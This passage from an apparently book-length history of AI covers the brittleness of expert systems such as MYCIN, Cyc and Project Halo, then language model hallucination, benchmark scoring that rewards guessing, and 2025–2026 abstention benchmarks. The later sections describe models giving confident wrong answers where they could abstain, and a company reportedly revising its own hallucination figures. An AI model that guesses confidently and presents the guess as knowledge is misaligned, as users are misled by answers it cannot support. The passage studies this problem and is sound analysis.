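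INTERNIST-1 had the much harder task of diagnosing diseases across all of internal medicine, and its knowledge base covered more than 500 of them. *INTERNIST-I, an Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports a test of the program on 19 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as exercises. Tissue examination had confirmed 43 diagnoses in these patients, so the researchers could compare the program's answers with firmer evidence than expert opinion.

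INTERNIST-1 found 25 of the 43 diagnoses, the physicians who had treated the patients found 28, and the experts who discussed the cases for the journal found 35. Although the program came close to the treating physicians, Miller and colleagues concluded that it was not reliable enough for clinical use. It could not reason properly about anatomy or the order in which symptoms had developed, and it sometimes attributed a finding to the wrong disease. These weaknesses came more from the kinds of knowledge the program could represent than from individual bad entries, so repairing it rule by rule would not have removed them.

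Twelve years later, *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (Berner et al., 1994) tested Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, a descendant of INTERNIST-1, on summaries of 105 difficult cases from real patients. Experts supplied their own lists of reasonable diagnoses for comparison. Depending on the program, the suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases, and no program was best on every measure.

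On average, the programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses on the experts' original lists. Each also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but considered relevant on reflection. Only 19% to 37% of a program's suggestions were relevant on average. The suggestions could remind a physician of a forgotten possibility, but the physician still had to know enough to reject most of them.

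## Failure outside the intended domain, 1983 to 2004

MYCIN matched Stanford's specialists on ten meningitis cases of the kind its builders had in mind. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, described how it handled a case they had not planned for. If a user reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but cholera causes severe diarrhea, and the patient would most likely have died long before the two weeks were over.

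MYCIN's answer was reasonable if the question was which drug works against the organism, but the physician was asking how to treat the patient. Every entry MYCIN used could still have been true, and every inference valid. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, pointed out that MYCIN's ontology, the set of things it could have information about, included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. MYCIN therefore had no way to represent that a patient might die during the treatment it recommended.

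Later in his lecture, in *Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy adds that MYCIN made no prognosis, so it could not answer "What will happen if I give this patient penicillin?" Its treatment rules, including the one about tetracycline, gave recommendations without the effects that justified them. To handle cholera properly, a program would also have to reason about two processes at once, since the patient loses fluid while the drug is killing the bacteria. Every notation McCarthy knew of described an event by the situation it led to, which did not cover overlapping events.

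McCarthy called expert systems brittle because they were difficult to extend beyond their original scope and usually did not recognize their own limitations. *Legionella*, the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, is an example of the first problem, because scientists came to understand it only after MYCIN was finished. When a user typed the name of a new bacterium, MYCIN returned "unrecognized response". This was unhelpful, but at least the physician then knew to look elsewhere.

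Cholera got past this check because MYCIN had an entry for the organism. *Major Lessons from This Work* puts the number of organisms on MYCIN's list at 120. A program can easily check whether a name is on a list, but that does not establish whether its rules cover everything important about the case. The MYCIN team recommended its methods for problems where a limited vocabulary covered everything a user would need to describe. MYCIN left the physician to judge whether a patient's problem was of this kind. The team could block particular absurdities by hand, as it did with the age condition that kept MYCIN from asking whether a child was an alcoholic, but it evidently had not done so for cholera.

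### Would a physician have noticed?

McCarthy also noted that a physician would presumably know that the diarrhea in the cholera example needed treatment and would find out elsewhere how to treat it. When he asked experts whether MYCIN could be sold to doctors to run on their own computers, they disagreed. Some thought it would be acceptable if somebody kept the medical knowledge up to date. Others said that MYCIN was not close to usable outside experiments because it couldn't detect when a case was beyond its limits. McCarthy suspected that this objection came partly from programmers' habit of thinking that users are idiots.

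*Common Sense Reasoning* prints the discussion that followed McCarthy's lecture, which includes a more careful version of the reply. An audience member suggested that the patient would be safe only if at least two of the three parties (program, physician and patient) had common sense. McCarthy answered that the physician was supposed to supply it, and that it wasn't clear whether MYCIN needed its own. He thought many other kinds of programs clearly did.

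The reply is convincing for cholera, because any physician knows how dangerous it is. It is much weaker when the gap is in an area the physician knows little about, which is where they would most want a program's advice. No one knows how often MYCIN would have given such advice in practice, because its team never tried it on hospital wards.

### Common sense as the missing ingredient

In WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), the computer scientist Douglas Lenat recalled noticing in about 1983 that most of the AI field was hitting the same "brick wall", a lack of common sense. For instance, a medical program told about reddish spots on a rusty car might diagnose measles. Its rules about spots could be good for people, but it had no information that cars don't catch diseases.

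In another example, a researcher translated "X fell" as "gravity carried X downward". The program also had a rule that anyone who fell into a river would drown if they could not swim and had no friends to rescue them. Gravity has no arms, legs or friends, so the program could conclude that gravity had drowned. A person would reject this at once, though few people have ever had a reason to say that gravity can't drown.

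Lenat (1995) used a pair of sentences to show that understanding ordinary language also depends on such knowledge. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same, so a reader has to know something about police and demonstrations to tell who is meant. Lenat added that word statistics could not settle such questions. That was a fair judgment of the methods of 1995, but language models now routinely resolve pronouns like these.

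McCarthy and Lenat agreed that programs lacked common sense but disagreed about how much was left to discover. McCarthy thought researchers understood common sense only partially and still had trouble expressing it formally. People can use the fact that colliding objects often make a noise to produce a noise, avoid one, explain one or explain why there wasn't one. A production rule usually captures only one of these uses. Common sense also has many exceptions, such as penguins being birds that can't fly, and a program needs to accept new ones without somebody rewriting its existing statements.

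Lenat thought researchers already understood enough about representation and inference to start. The main obstacle, in his view, was the amount of knowledge that people would have to enter by hand. A program with enough knowledge could handle a surprising case by falling back on general knowledge or drawing an analogy with something from another field. It could also learn more by reading.

### Building Cyc

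Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium of American technology companies in Austin, Texas. *Evaluating CYC* (2016), by Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, describes the original plan, which was to encode 400 sample articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, along with everything a reader would need to know to understand them. The team soon concluded that this background knowledge mattered more than the articles. An encyclopedia leaves out facts its readers already know, such as that people have only one mother or that the dead stay dead.

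Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002) gives the example "George Bush is in Washington". A reader assumes that Bush's foot is there too, but a program needs an entry for that fact or a more general one from which to infer it. Cyc's staff went through newspapers, novels and advertisements looking for such assumptions and wrote them in a formal language. An inference engine then combined them to answer questions.

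A store of everything people take for granted will contain contradictions, such as "there are no vampires" and "Dracula is a vampire." Cyc put these statements in separate contexts, called microtheories, so that it could use the first for questions about the real world and the second for questions about the novel. Unlike Belnap's logic, which tolerated contradictions within a single store, this approach required somebody to assign each entry to the right context and the program to choose the right context for each question.

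Copeland, in *CYC*, examined the published descriptions of Cyc and thought its builders had badly underestimated the difficulty of representing common sense. One of the problems he discussed, about a gun, goes back to earlier work by Hanks and McDermott. An assassin loads the gun, waits two minutes and shoots Freda in the head. Suppose that Cyc has three rules:

- A person shot in the head with a loaded gun dies.
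- A loaded gun normally stays loaded.
- A living person normally stays alive.

Either the gun stayed loaded and Freda died, or it somehow became unloaded and she lived. Each account requires an exception to one of the last two rules, so the rules alone give no reason to prefer either.

Ramanathan Guha, who worked with Lenat on Cyc, proposed choosing the account with the fewest changes without a known kind of cause. If Cyc has an entry that shooting people with loaded guns causes death, and no entry about how guns become unloaded, it correctly concludes that Freda died. Copeland objected that this works only until somebody enters the fact that removing the bullets unloads a gun. Freda's death and the gun's unloading then both have a known kind of cause, and Cyc can't choose between the two accounts.

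In this case, adding a true and obvious fact to the knowledge base stops the program from giving a correct answer. Copeland's argument is about the method as published and doesn't show how often such cases arose in practice. But it is a serious problem for a project that planned to improve mainly by adding millions of facts.

### Vaughan Pratt's visit

Few outsiders questioned Cyc directly. Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, did so in a short session in 1994, ten years into the project, for which he had prepared a long list of questions. *CYC* (Stoffer, 2000) quotes one that requires Cyc to work out the difference in height between Tom and Harry, given that Dick is 2 inches taller than Harry and 3 inches shorter than Tom. Other questions on the list were whether Tom could be taller than himself, or shorter than Dick.

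Pratt never got to ask these. Finney (2001), in *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a message to a mailing list, summarizes Pratt's report and says that the prepared questions were obviously far beyond what anyone could expect of Cyc. The session turned up gaps in much simpler knowledge:

| Cyc had the information that ... | Cyc lacked the information that ... |
|---|---|
| bread is food | bread is not a drink |
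| lack of food causes hunger, and people can die of starvation | hunger and starvation are related |
| the planets have certain relative sizes | the planets have certain actual sizes |
| the Earth has an atmosphere | the sky is blue |

Pratt later told Stanford Magazine that Cyc contained the fact that soup comes in eight-ounce quantities but not the fact that people die without food. This account and the second row of the table can both be right, although they seem to conflict. If Cyc had no link between hunger and starvation, it could contain both facts on the left and still be unable to infer that people die without food.

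Finney concluded that Cyc's answers depended on whether somebody had entered the particular fact, and that few of its entries led to interesting conclusions. The visit was a single informal session, so it does not give an error rate, but it does show that Cyc's limits were hard to predict. Somebody who can say that people die of starvation almost certainly also knows that starving people are hungry, but Cyc could answer one question correctly and still lack closely related facts. MYCIN's limits were easier to predict because its subject could be described in a sentence that a physician could remember.

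Cyc did better when people had prepared it for a subject. In July 1998 the Pentagon gave Cyc and about a dozen other AI systems 300 pages of data each, followed by a series of complicated questions. According to Cycorp, the company that had taken over the project, Cyc scored higher than all the others put together. Finney saw no conflict with Pratt's findings. The contest tested how well a team could enter new material and reason with it, which Cyc's staff had practiced for years, while Pratt had looked for knowledge that nobody had entered for the occasion.

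### What forty years of entries achieved

By 2002 Cyc held about 1.5 million assertions, roughly three times as many as when Pratt tried it, and had taken $60 million and 600 person-years of work. Pratt still thought the approach was wrong and that researchers should improve computers' ability to reason with facts instead of supplying more facts. Lenat replied that such critics wanted a formula for intelligence short enough to put on a T-shirt, and that until somebody found one, Cyc's approach was the only way to give a computer common sense.

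In *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Yuxi Liu estimates that Cyc eventually reached about 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to build. In 1990, Lenat expected Cyc to have enough knowledge by about 1995 to start learning mainly by reading. Liu found that this never happened, although Lenat repeatedly predicted that it was close.

Ernest Davis presumed that nearly all of Cyc's entries were true, because people had written them by hand. False entries were therefore probably not the problem. Researchers evaluating Cyc would mainly have to measure what it lacked, but nobody knows how to draw a representative sample of common sense. Even with the right facts, a program has to avoid using the wrong ones, as Copeland's gun example illustrates.

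Davis reported that most AI researchers, including many who worked on representing knowledge, regarded Cyc as an elaborate failure. Few people outside Cycorp used it. Davis was less certain that it had failed, because the company had published so little that outsiders could not tell whether they were neglecting something valuable. The psychologist Gary Marcus was more hopeful. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), he called Cyc a serious effort to deal with the subtlety of everyday inference.

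Some later evidence comes from CycIC, a set of test questions that Cycorp generated from Cyc. In *Question templates in the CycIC training set* (2020), Davis found that the questions mostly showed a huge classification of things and their properties, with a "random collection of inference techniques". One template, about whether something would be damaged when it hit concrete, accounted for 247 questions. These are fairly poor results for decades of work, though the test questions may not show everything Cyc could do.

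### A chemistry examination

Project Halo was a far more controlled test of hand-built knowledge. Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, wanted to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer new questions across the sciences. To find out how far existing methods would go, it gave three teams four months to encode the same 70 pages of an introductory chemistry textbook. The pages covered material from the syllabus for Advanced Placement (AP) chemistry, a course that American high school students take for college credit.

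Vulcan then locked the finished systems away on identical computers and released an exam of 100 new questions. Each team had two weeks to translate the questions into its own formal language. A committee checked that the translations neither added nor omitted information. Three chemistry professors graded every answer separately for correctness and for the quality of its justification.

| | SRI International | Ontoprise | Cycorp |
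|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A library of general concepts | Nothing | Part of Cyc |
| Who encoded the chemistry | Knowledge engineers and four chemists | Knowledge engineers | Knowledge engineers |
| Correct on multiple choice | About 70% | About 70% | Slightly above 50% |
| Overall rank for correctness | First | Second | Third |
| Time to answer the examination | About 5 hours | About 2 hours | Over 12 hours |

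Most of the graders' overall scores for correctness were above 40%. That is comparable to a 3 on the AP scale of 1 to 5, and the average student scored 2.82. Vulcan had deliberately set a hard test and expected the systems to do worse. The comparison with students makes the systems look somewhat better than they were, because the systems had to cover only 70 pages and people had already translated the English questions into logic.

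The results gave little support to the idea that a large store of general knowledge prevents brittleness. Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than either of the others, but the team could not show any measurable benefit from the extra knowledge. Cycorp did no better even on the part of the examination that went slightly beyond the syllabus and required some common sense, where SRI had a clear lead.

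Chemistry questions are not a full test of common sense, however, and Cycorp's engineers may not have had time to connect Cyc's existing knowledge to the new material. Part of the gap in the multiple-choice section came from exam technique. If Cycorp's system could not prove one answer right, it tried to prove the others wrong, and it sometimes returned the letters of several answers it could not rule out. These responses accurately reflected what it had established, but the graders gave them no credit.

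All three systems lost more points on justifications than on answers, partly because a system that had no answer could not justify one. But the graders also disliked many justifications of correct answers. Cycorp's program could translate any step of its proof into English automatically, and some of the results ran to more than 16 pages. The graders rarely found mistakes in them but complained that the important chemistry was "buried" in trivial steps. Like MYCIN's traces, these justifications recorded the reasoning completely but were not necessarily useful explanations. The graders preferred SRI's justifications, in which knowledge engineers had written the English for each rule and chosen which steps to show.

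### Questions that defeated all three teams

One question that all three systems failed badly was about a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid. It asked for the pH and whether the result was acceptable. The usual method counts only the hydrogen ions that come from the acid:

[H⁺] ≈ √(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, so pH ≈ 7.4

A pH above 7 means the solution is alkaline, which is impossible for an acid in pure water. The method is normally a good approximation, but in such a dilute solution most hydrogen ions come from the water itself. The student has to notice that a procedure that usually works has produced nonsense, and explain why.

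MYCIN's cholera advice was wrong for a similar reason. Each program had a method that worked on ordinary cases but no representation of when that method would fail. All three Halo systems also failed to answer another question, about whether chemists' approximations could ever lead to significant errors. The Halo teams had encoded a good deal of chemistry but much less about the limits of chemists' methods.

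Other failures had a different cause. One question was about the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of it. The small 3 counts oxygen atoms in one molecule, and the large 3 counts molecules. The systems had enough information to work this out, but nobody had given them a procedure for comparing two things. Adding facts about chemistry would not have helped them answer it.

When the teams analyzed every point they had lost, they found many places where they had encoded knowledge incorrectly or at the wrong level of detail, or had overlooked an assumption. SRI benefited from having chemists involved from the start, and the other teams said they would do the same next time. The textbook had not been enough, because it assumed background knowledge that the engineers didn't have.

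Each team's work cost roughly $10,000 per page, or about $700,000 for the 70 pages. Nobody could encode the world's scientific knowledge at that price. *Project Halo Update* describes the next system, AURA, which let experts in physics, chemistry and biology build a knowledge base themselves.

### What experts can't dictate

Two social scientists doubted that better tools or more patient interviews would solve the problem. The sociologist Harry Collins had studied scientists trying to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s. None succeeded from written instructions alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one, and they picked up skills that nobody had thought to write down, or could have. Collins called this tacit knowledge and argued that much of any expertise is tacit. People learn it by working with others in their profession, so a knowledge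 engineer can't collect it as a list of rules.

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent years observing the knowledge engineers who built expert systems. She found that they tended to treat knowledge as something already in an expert's head that they only had to extract. They relied heavily on interviews and seldom watched the experts at work. But what people say about their work can differ a great deal from what they do, and an interview with one specialist leaves out what nurses, other colleagues and patients know.

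Clancey's experience with MYCIN supports part of this criticism, since physicians often couldn't say why their own rules were right. But the criticism does not show that rules are useless without tacit knowledge, since MYCIN gave good advice on meningitis and the Halo systems did about as well as a typical student. Collins explained such successes by arguing that users supply what the machine lacks, usually without noticing. A physician who reads MYCIN's advice on cholera and also treats the diarrhea is doing this. On this view, a program will look more capable than it is on its own if experts choose the test cases, prepare the summaries and interpret the advice.

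### Why the industry shrank

Meanwhile, companies had invested heavily in expert systems, by common estimates about $1 billion in 1985 alone. The boom was over by the end of the decade. Senator describes several causes, only some of them related to the quality of the programs' answers.

The technical causes included brittleness, a lack of common sense, and poor handling of incomplete or uncertain information. Expert systems also could not learn, so people had to revise them by hand as the world changed. Even XCON, a successful system, needed constant revision. Many people in the field came to see the labor of acquiring knowledge as the main obstacle to useful AI.

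Other causes would have hurt the industry even if every answer had been right. Companies such as Teknowledge and IntelliCorp sold "shells", which were inference engines without a knowledge base. Acquiring the knowledge was most of the cost of an expert system, so customers had little use for a shell and wanted a finished product for their own business. Manufacturers such as Symbolics sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language used in most AI research. General-purpose workstations soon did the same work for much less money.

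Many expert systems also did not fit into the organizations that bought them. Diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so a program that only made diagnoses could not save a doctor much time. At an airline, different employees may handle the same reservation over several days, and what they mainly need is a shared database. A program that gave excellent advice was of limited use if it could not exchange data with the company's other systems. Senator also blames researchers and companies for promising too much, which made the disappointment worse when customers discovered the systems' limitations.

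The market's collapse is therefore weak evidence about how well rules represent knowledge. Rule-based processing survived under another name as a useful feature of database software from Oracle and other companies. Cycorp never achieved the general intelligence that Lenat had predicted, but it kept finding paying customers for decades.

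## Language models that guess, 2019 to 2026

MYCIN rejected the names of bacteria that were not on its list, and TQA, the land-records system in White Plains, stopped at words missing from its dictionary. Both programs looked things up, and a lookup can fail, so their programmers had to decide what should happen when it did. Often the easiest choice was to have the program report that it had found nothing. The closed-world assumption was riskier, because it made a program answer "no" when a lookup failed.

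A language model can process any name, even one that somebody has just made up, because its tokens include fragments of words. It has no list of permitted words and no lookup that can fail. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the probabilities always add up to 1. If someone asks for the birthday of a person who never appeared in the training text, the model may spread its probability over hundreds of dates, but the software still picks one. The model produces "I don't know" only if training has made that sequence of tokens likely enough.

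For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for the day and month of Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in the autumn.

### Language models as knowledge bases

In 2019 it was news that a language model could supply facts at all. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned stored facts into sentences with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked which word a model ranked first. On facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, Google's BERT was right 32.3% of the time. A conventional program that extracted facts from text, with extra help in matching names, scored 33.8%. BERT did best (74.5%) where each subject has one answer and each answer one subject,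 as with countries and capitals, and worst (24.3%) where a subject can have several answers and an answer several subjects.

This result appealed to anyone who had paid for a hand-built knowledge base, because nobody had encoded the facts, chosen the relations or written a rule. But the test did not allow BERT to answer "not found". BERT always ranked the words in its vocabulary, so it produced a first choice whether or not it had learned the fact. Kassner and Schütze (2020) then found that the word "not" had little effect on the answers of models of this kind, which tended to complete both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly".

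In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested language models for errors that could become more common as the models got better at predicting text. They wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a superstition or misconception, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful. In one family, the largest model, with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights), was 17% less truthful than one about a sixtieth of its size. Lin and colleagues suggested that the larger models had learned the misconceptions better, because repeating them helps predict what people write.

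Small models scored as more truthful partly because they gave more uninformative answers, which counted as truthful. Lin and colleagues had also discarded many questions that the largest GPT-3 answered correctly, which lowered that model's score, but smaller models also scored higher in other model families.

The finding that larger models are less truthful applies to models from 2021 that had been trained only to predict text. Developers now train a model further before releasing it, often on people's ratings of its answers, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that this post-training reduces conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. In the MASK experiments of 2025, models trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs. TruthfulQA is also a weaker test than it was, because its questions and answers have been public for five years and a model may have learned them.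 A model can still be wrong because its sources are, just as a symbolic program can be wrong because of the false entry about Houston, but the model's sources can contain the same error written by thousands of people.

### Errors from error-free text

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model would make false statements even if its training text contained none, so false sources can't be the only cause.

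Their proof compares producing statements with judging them. Take a set of plausible statements, some valid and some false, and imagine a classifier that has to label each one. Half of its test consists of valid statements from the training distribution, and half of falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can serve as such a classifier: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible falsehoods. A model that rarely produced falsehoods would do well at this test. So if the test is hard, the model must produce falsehoods:

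err ≥ 2 · err_c − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_c is the classifier's error rate, and |V| is the number of valid statements. If valid and false statements look exactly alike, the classifier can do no better than tossing a coin, so err_c is ½ and the first term on the right is 100%. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

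The last term, δ, measures miscalibration relative to the training text, not relative to how often answers are right. It is the difference between how often the model produces statements to which it assigns a probability above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training distribution. Training to predict text tends to make δ small. If δ were large, simply scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the predictions, so training would be incomplete.

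Birthdays are hard because they follow no pattern. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already connected such facts to a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that it was one of the 200, in which case the other 999 contain nothing about that person's birthday. The next statement therefore has about a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday is not in the training text.

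For these people, the model has learned the format of a birthday but not the correct date. If it states their birthdays as often as real text does, it will get about 364 in 365 wrong, so roughly 20% of all its birthday statements will be false. The facts that appeared once are used only to estimate how much is missing, so a model could memorize all 200 of them perfectly and still have this error rate. Models seldom make mistakes about Einstein's birthday, which appears in many texts.

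Other errors come from limits on what the model can represent. When asked how many D's there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The question contains the information needed to answer it, but the model receives the word as a few tokens, such as "EEP", rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

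Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. They point out that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates, using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, if it replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system is close to a question answering program of the 1960s. By their theorem, it must have a large δ, so it is a poor model of text in general. Developers do not have to stop at a bare text predictor, which cannot avoid errors on facts like these.

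### Grading that rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to say that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to measure their models reward guessing instead. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining. If two models know the same facts, the one that guesses when unsure will rank higher on every such test than the one that abstains. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined used this scoring. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but could still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

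Their remedy is to charge for errors and to announce the charge. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with confidence p in its answer then expects to score

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score by (1 − t) gives p − t, so answering has a positive expected score exactly when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The paper gives the penalty as 2, but that would put the threshold at two thirds. The table shows the expected score for answering; abstaining always scores 0.

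| Confidence in the answer | No penalty | Penalty 1 (threshold 50%) | Penalty 3 (threshold 75%) | Penalty 9 (threshold 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Several school examinations, including older versions of the American SAT, have subtracted points for wrong answers, and hallucination researchers have long used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the threshold in each question, because no single model can be best at every unstated threshold unless it is always right. They would add the penalties to the main benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, instead of creating more specialized hallucination tests that developers can neglect.

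### An earlier contest with unanswerable questions

Organizers of question answering contests had faced part of this problem about 25 years earlier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran an annual contest called TREC, in which programs searched a large collection of news articles for answers to short factual questions. In the first two years, every question had an answer in the collection. The third contest, described in NIST's *Proceedings* (2001), dropped that guarantee and let a program reply "NIL" if it found no answer. One entry, QUANTUM, decided when to do so by looking for a sharp drop in the scores of its candidate answers.

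The 2002 contest added confidence. Voorhees (2003), in *Evaluating the Evaluation*, gives the reason: in many applications a wrong answer is much worse than "Don't know". Each program gave one response to each of 500 questions and ranked its responses from most to least confident. With Q questions, the score was

(1/Q) × the sum, over every rank i, of (number correct in the first i ranks)/i

A program that gets two of four questions right scores 0.79 if it ranks the right answers first and 0.21 if it ranks them last. One entry was better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones, and so beat another that had answered 19 more questions correctly.

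The programs were much worse at recognizing when the collection held no answer. Its articles, about a million in all, contained no known answer to 46 of the questions, and apart from the top entry, the leading programs identified these poorly. Many used NIL to report, accurately, that their search had failed, and put it at the bottom of the ranking. In the contest, NIL was supposed to mean that the collection contained no answer.

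TREC's score also did less to discourage guessing than Voorhees's reason for it might suggest. If the collection contained an answer, NIL earned no more than a wrong answer. Guessing therefore made sense whenever the guess was more likely to be right than NIL, and a program could limit the harm to its score by ranking the guess low. The contest rewarded programs for identifying doubtful answers but not for withholding them. The penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose would reward both.

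### Doubts about the argument

*Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's older framework defines facts as whatever the source of the training text might contain. For a model trained on Wikipedia, this closed-world assumption counts any statement absent from Wikipedia as a hallucination, even if it is true, but never counts a repetition of Wikipedia's mistakes. The 2025 version lets the set of falsehoods be anything, so it can use real truth and falsity, but it assumes that the training text is free of error. Errors in real text should only raise the model's error rate, so the bound probably still holds, though it covers only one source of falsehoods and does not measure truthfulness.

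The 20% figure also depends on the theorem's assumption that each right answer is random and unrelated to the others. That assumption fits birthdays, but a model can infer which language people speak in a small Bavarian town from what it has learned about Bavaria, even if it has never read about that town's language. The share of facts that appear once is therefore a poor guide to error rates on most subjects.

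A scoring rule can only help a model whose confidence roughly matches its accuracy. If a model is 95% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time, a 3-point penalty for wrong answers will lower its score, but by its own estimate it should still answer the same questions. Results OpenAI published in 2023 showed that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and noticeably less so afterward. Developers would have to train models for calibration as well as abstention. Researchers can check calibration by comparing a model's answers at several announced confidence thresholds.

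When a language model can use a search engine, something like a failed lookup becomes possible again. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucinations, but if the search finds nothing useful and the test still gives no credit for abstaining, guessing is still the best policy.

The argument is weakest in the step from benchmarks to behavior. Kalai and colleagues show which policy would maximize a score, but not that developers train only for those scores. A company whose customers complain about false answers has its own reasons to reduce them. Later test results show how much room developers have to do so.

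### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, introduced a benchmark in November 2025 that penalizes errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its questions, which cover more than 40 topics in business, law, health, science, the humanities and software. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, so answering raises the expected score whenever confidence is above 50%.

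The benchmark's separate "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or answering in part. When the test appeared, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of questions correctly, the highest share of any model. Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%, so Grok 4 gave wrong answers to about 39 of every hundred questions in the test and GPT-5 to about 49. Artificial Analysis announced that all but three of the models it tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

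In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its test. These are some results on the revised test, from the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* and its November article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Hallucination rate |
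|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google), high effort | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), medium effort | 4% |
| LFM3-1.7B, a very small model | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), maximum effort | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), maximum effort | 59% |

The range is good evidence that guessing is not simply inherent in language models and that developers can change it. Google's models abstain on most of the questions they can't answer correctly, while OpenAI's best model guesses on more than half of the ones it can't. All these developers face roughly the same public benchmarks, so the way tests are graded can be only part of the explanation.

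They have also changed it quickly. Artificial Analysis reported in *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) that the rate on the original questions fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while the share of right answers rose by four points. Google had earlier lowered the rate by 38 points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. These improvements came after Artificial Analysis added the test to its main index, the kind of change Kalai and colleagues asked for. The timing fits their argument, but too much else changed between these models to attribute the improvements to the index. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is not directly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 51% because the questions were different.

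A model can have a low rate and still know little. MiniCPM5-1B, which is small enough to run on a phone, had the lowest rate on the original questions, at 1%. A system that abstained on every question would score 0%. Jackson and colleagues saw a use for models that know little but abstain reliably, because they can pass a question to a search tool when they don't know the answer.

A model can have a high hallucination rate even when most of its answers are true. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the revised test, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which implies false answers to about 12% of all the questions. Since it failed to answer only 21% correctly, its hallucination rate must be well over half. The 12% is the useful figure for a user who wants to know how often to expect a false answer, and the hallucination rate is more useful for deciding whether the model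 can be relied on to decline when it lacks the right answer. A hallucination rate means very little unless the questions and the denominator are also given. Artificial Analysis measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while OpenAI's own figure was 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% around the launch, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*.

### Questions that have no answer

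Each AA-Omniscience question has a right answer that some model might know, but other questions have no right answer, or none yet. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 sets of questions to test whether models would decline to give a definite answer in such cases. Some of the questions are open problems, some are matters of taste, some rely on outdated information, and some leave out something essential. "What is the capital of the state containing Springfield?" would be an example of the last kind, because many states have a Springfield.

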